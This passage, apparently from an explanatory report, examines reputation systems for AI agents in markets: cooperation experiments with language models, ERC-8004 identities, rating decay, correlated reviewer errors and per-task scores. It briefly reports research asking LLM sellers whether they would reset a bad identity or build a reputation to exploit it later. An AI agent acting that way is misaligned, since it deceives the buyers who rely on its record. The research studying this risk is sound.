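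| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no support | 7% |
| New partners, with the partner's history and that of its earlier partners | 23% |
| New partners, with the partner's own history only | 32% |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for both sides | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, well above the minimum the theory requires. But the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet. In Friedman and Resnick's model, agents have to do the opposite, or a cheat can always do better by starting again with no history. Reputation even worked slightly better when the game was less likely to continue, although agents then had less reason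 to protect their reputations.

Several differences could explain the gap between these results. Zhu and colleagues gave the future a weight of 0.99 and let agents explain their judgements in words, while Tewolde and colleagues showed them only a record of the last three rounds. The two studies also used different models. For the workshop, the ranking is probably more useful than the exact percentages. It suggests that a contract that pays the supplier on delivery would help more than the supplier's star rating.

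None of these three experiments let a cheating agent change its name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which researchers ask sellers with bad reviews whether they want to reset their identity. The researchers also ask sellers whether they would cut prices to build a good reputation quickly, perhaps to exploit it later.

### When the score outlives the agent

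An agent can keep its score after its owner or model changes, whereas a human seller's record usually describes the same person throughout. ERC-8004 attaches feedback to the agent's ID number, which stays the same after a sale. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that the ratings effectively describe prompts, which may not perform the same way after someone buys them.

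The *ERC-8004* page from RNWY, a company that sells trust services, advertises an identity that its holder can't transfer. This would stop open sales, but the owner could still sell the private key. A ban would also have a drawback, because the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to stay honest until the end, as the economist Steven Tadelis found in work cited by Friedman and Resnick. If Keller Cables planned to close in December and couldn't sell its agent's good name, it would have less reason to deliver in November.

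Nookplot's profiles list the agent's model and link to earlier versions of the profile, so a buyer could discount ratings from before an update. But the owner reports the model, so a buyer would also need a way to detect an undeclared change of model, such as the behavioural measurements that Ramil and colleagues propose.

Another remedy is to give ratings less weight as they age, which works even if nobody reports the change. Cairn, the system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), does this with a statistical method that also keeps a few ratings from producing an extreme score. A simple version calculates the score as (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), so a single good rating gives 67% instead of 100%.

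Suppose Keller Cables got 40 good ratings 90 days ago, then switched to a worse model and has since had five bad ones. If every tally starts with one good and one bad rating, counting all ratings equally gives a score of 41/47, or 87%. If a rating loses half its weight every 30 days, the 40 old ones count as five and the score falls to 6/12, or 50%. Fading would also hurt a reliable supplier that gets few orders, since it would keep losing its good record.

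### When the reviewers share a model

Ten reviewers that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. They might all be impressed by a politely worded excuse for a late delivery, or all misread the same clause in a contract. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of n reviews is only as accurate as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten reviews are worth 1.8 independent reviews and 100 are worth just under two. This can happen even if all the reviewers are honest and have different owners, so the defences against fake identities don't help.

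No one seems to have published a measurement of ρ for agents that rate one another. A reputation system could record each reviewer's model and limit how much any one model contributes to a score. It would be better to hide that information from the agents, since visible model labels split agents into factions in one of the coordination experiments. It is also safer to base scores on facts that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as the delivery date or a refund, than on opinions.

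### When the next job is different

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a separate reputation for each type of task, since an agent may be good at reviewing code but poor at creative writing. *AgentReputation* (2026) suggests "reputation cards" for particular contexts, backed by a record of how someone checked the work. The Nexus Guard's areas of trust serve the same purpose.

Separate scores leave less evidence for each one. If Keller Cables has 60 ratings, perhaps 40 are for brake cables, 15 for gear cables and five for custom orders. On ERC-8004, where rated agents have only a few records each, most categories would be empty. An agent that moves into a new line of work would also have to earn trust again as a newcomer, and *AgentReputation* lists starting without a record as an unsolved problem. A compromise is to begin with the agent's overall score and rely more on its score for the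 new work as ratings come in.

The size of an order also matters, because a supplier that was honest about forty €15 orders may still cheat on a €50,000 one. *AgentValve* (2026) warns against letting a public score directly decide a payment, because the reputation system doesn't limit how much a buyer could lose. The workshop could use ratings to choose a supplier, but base the largest advance it will pay on how much it can afford to lose.
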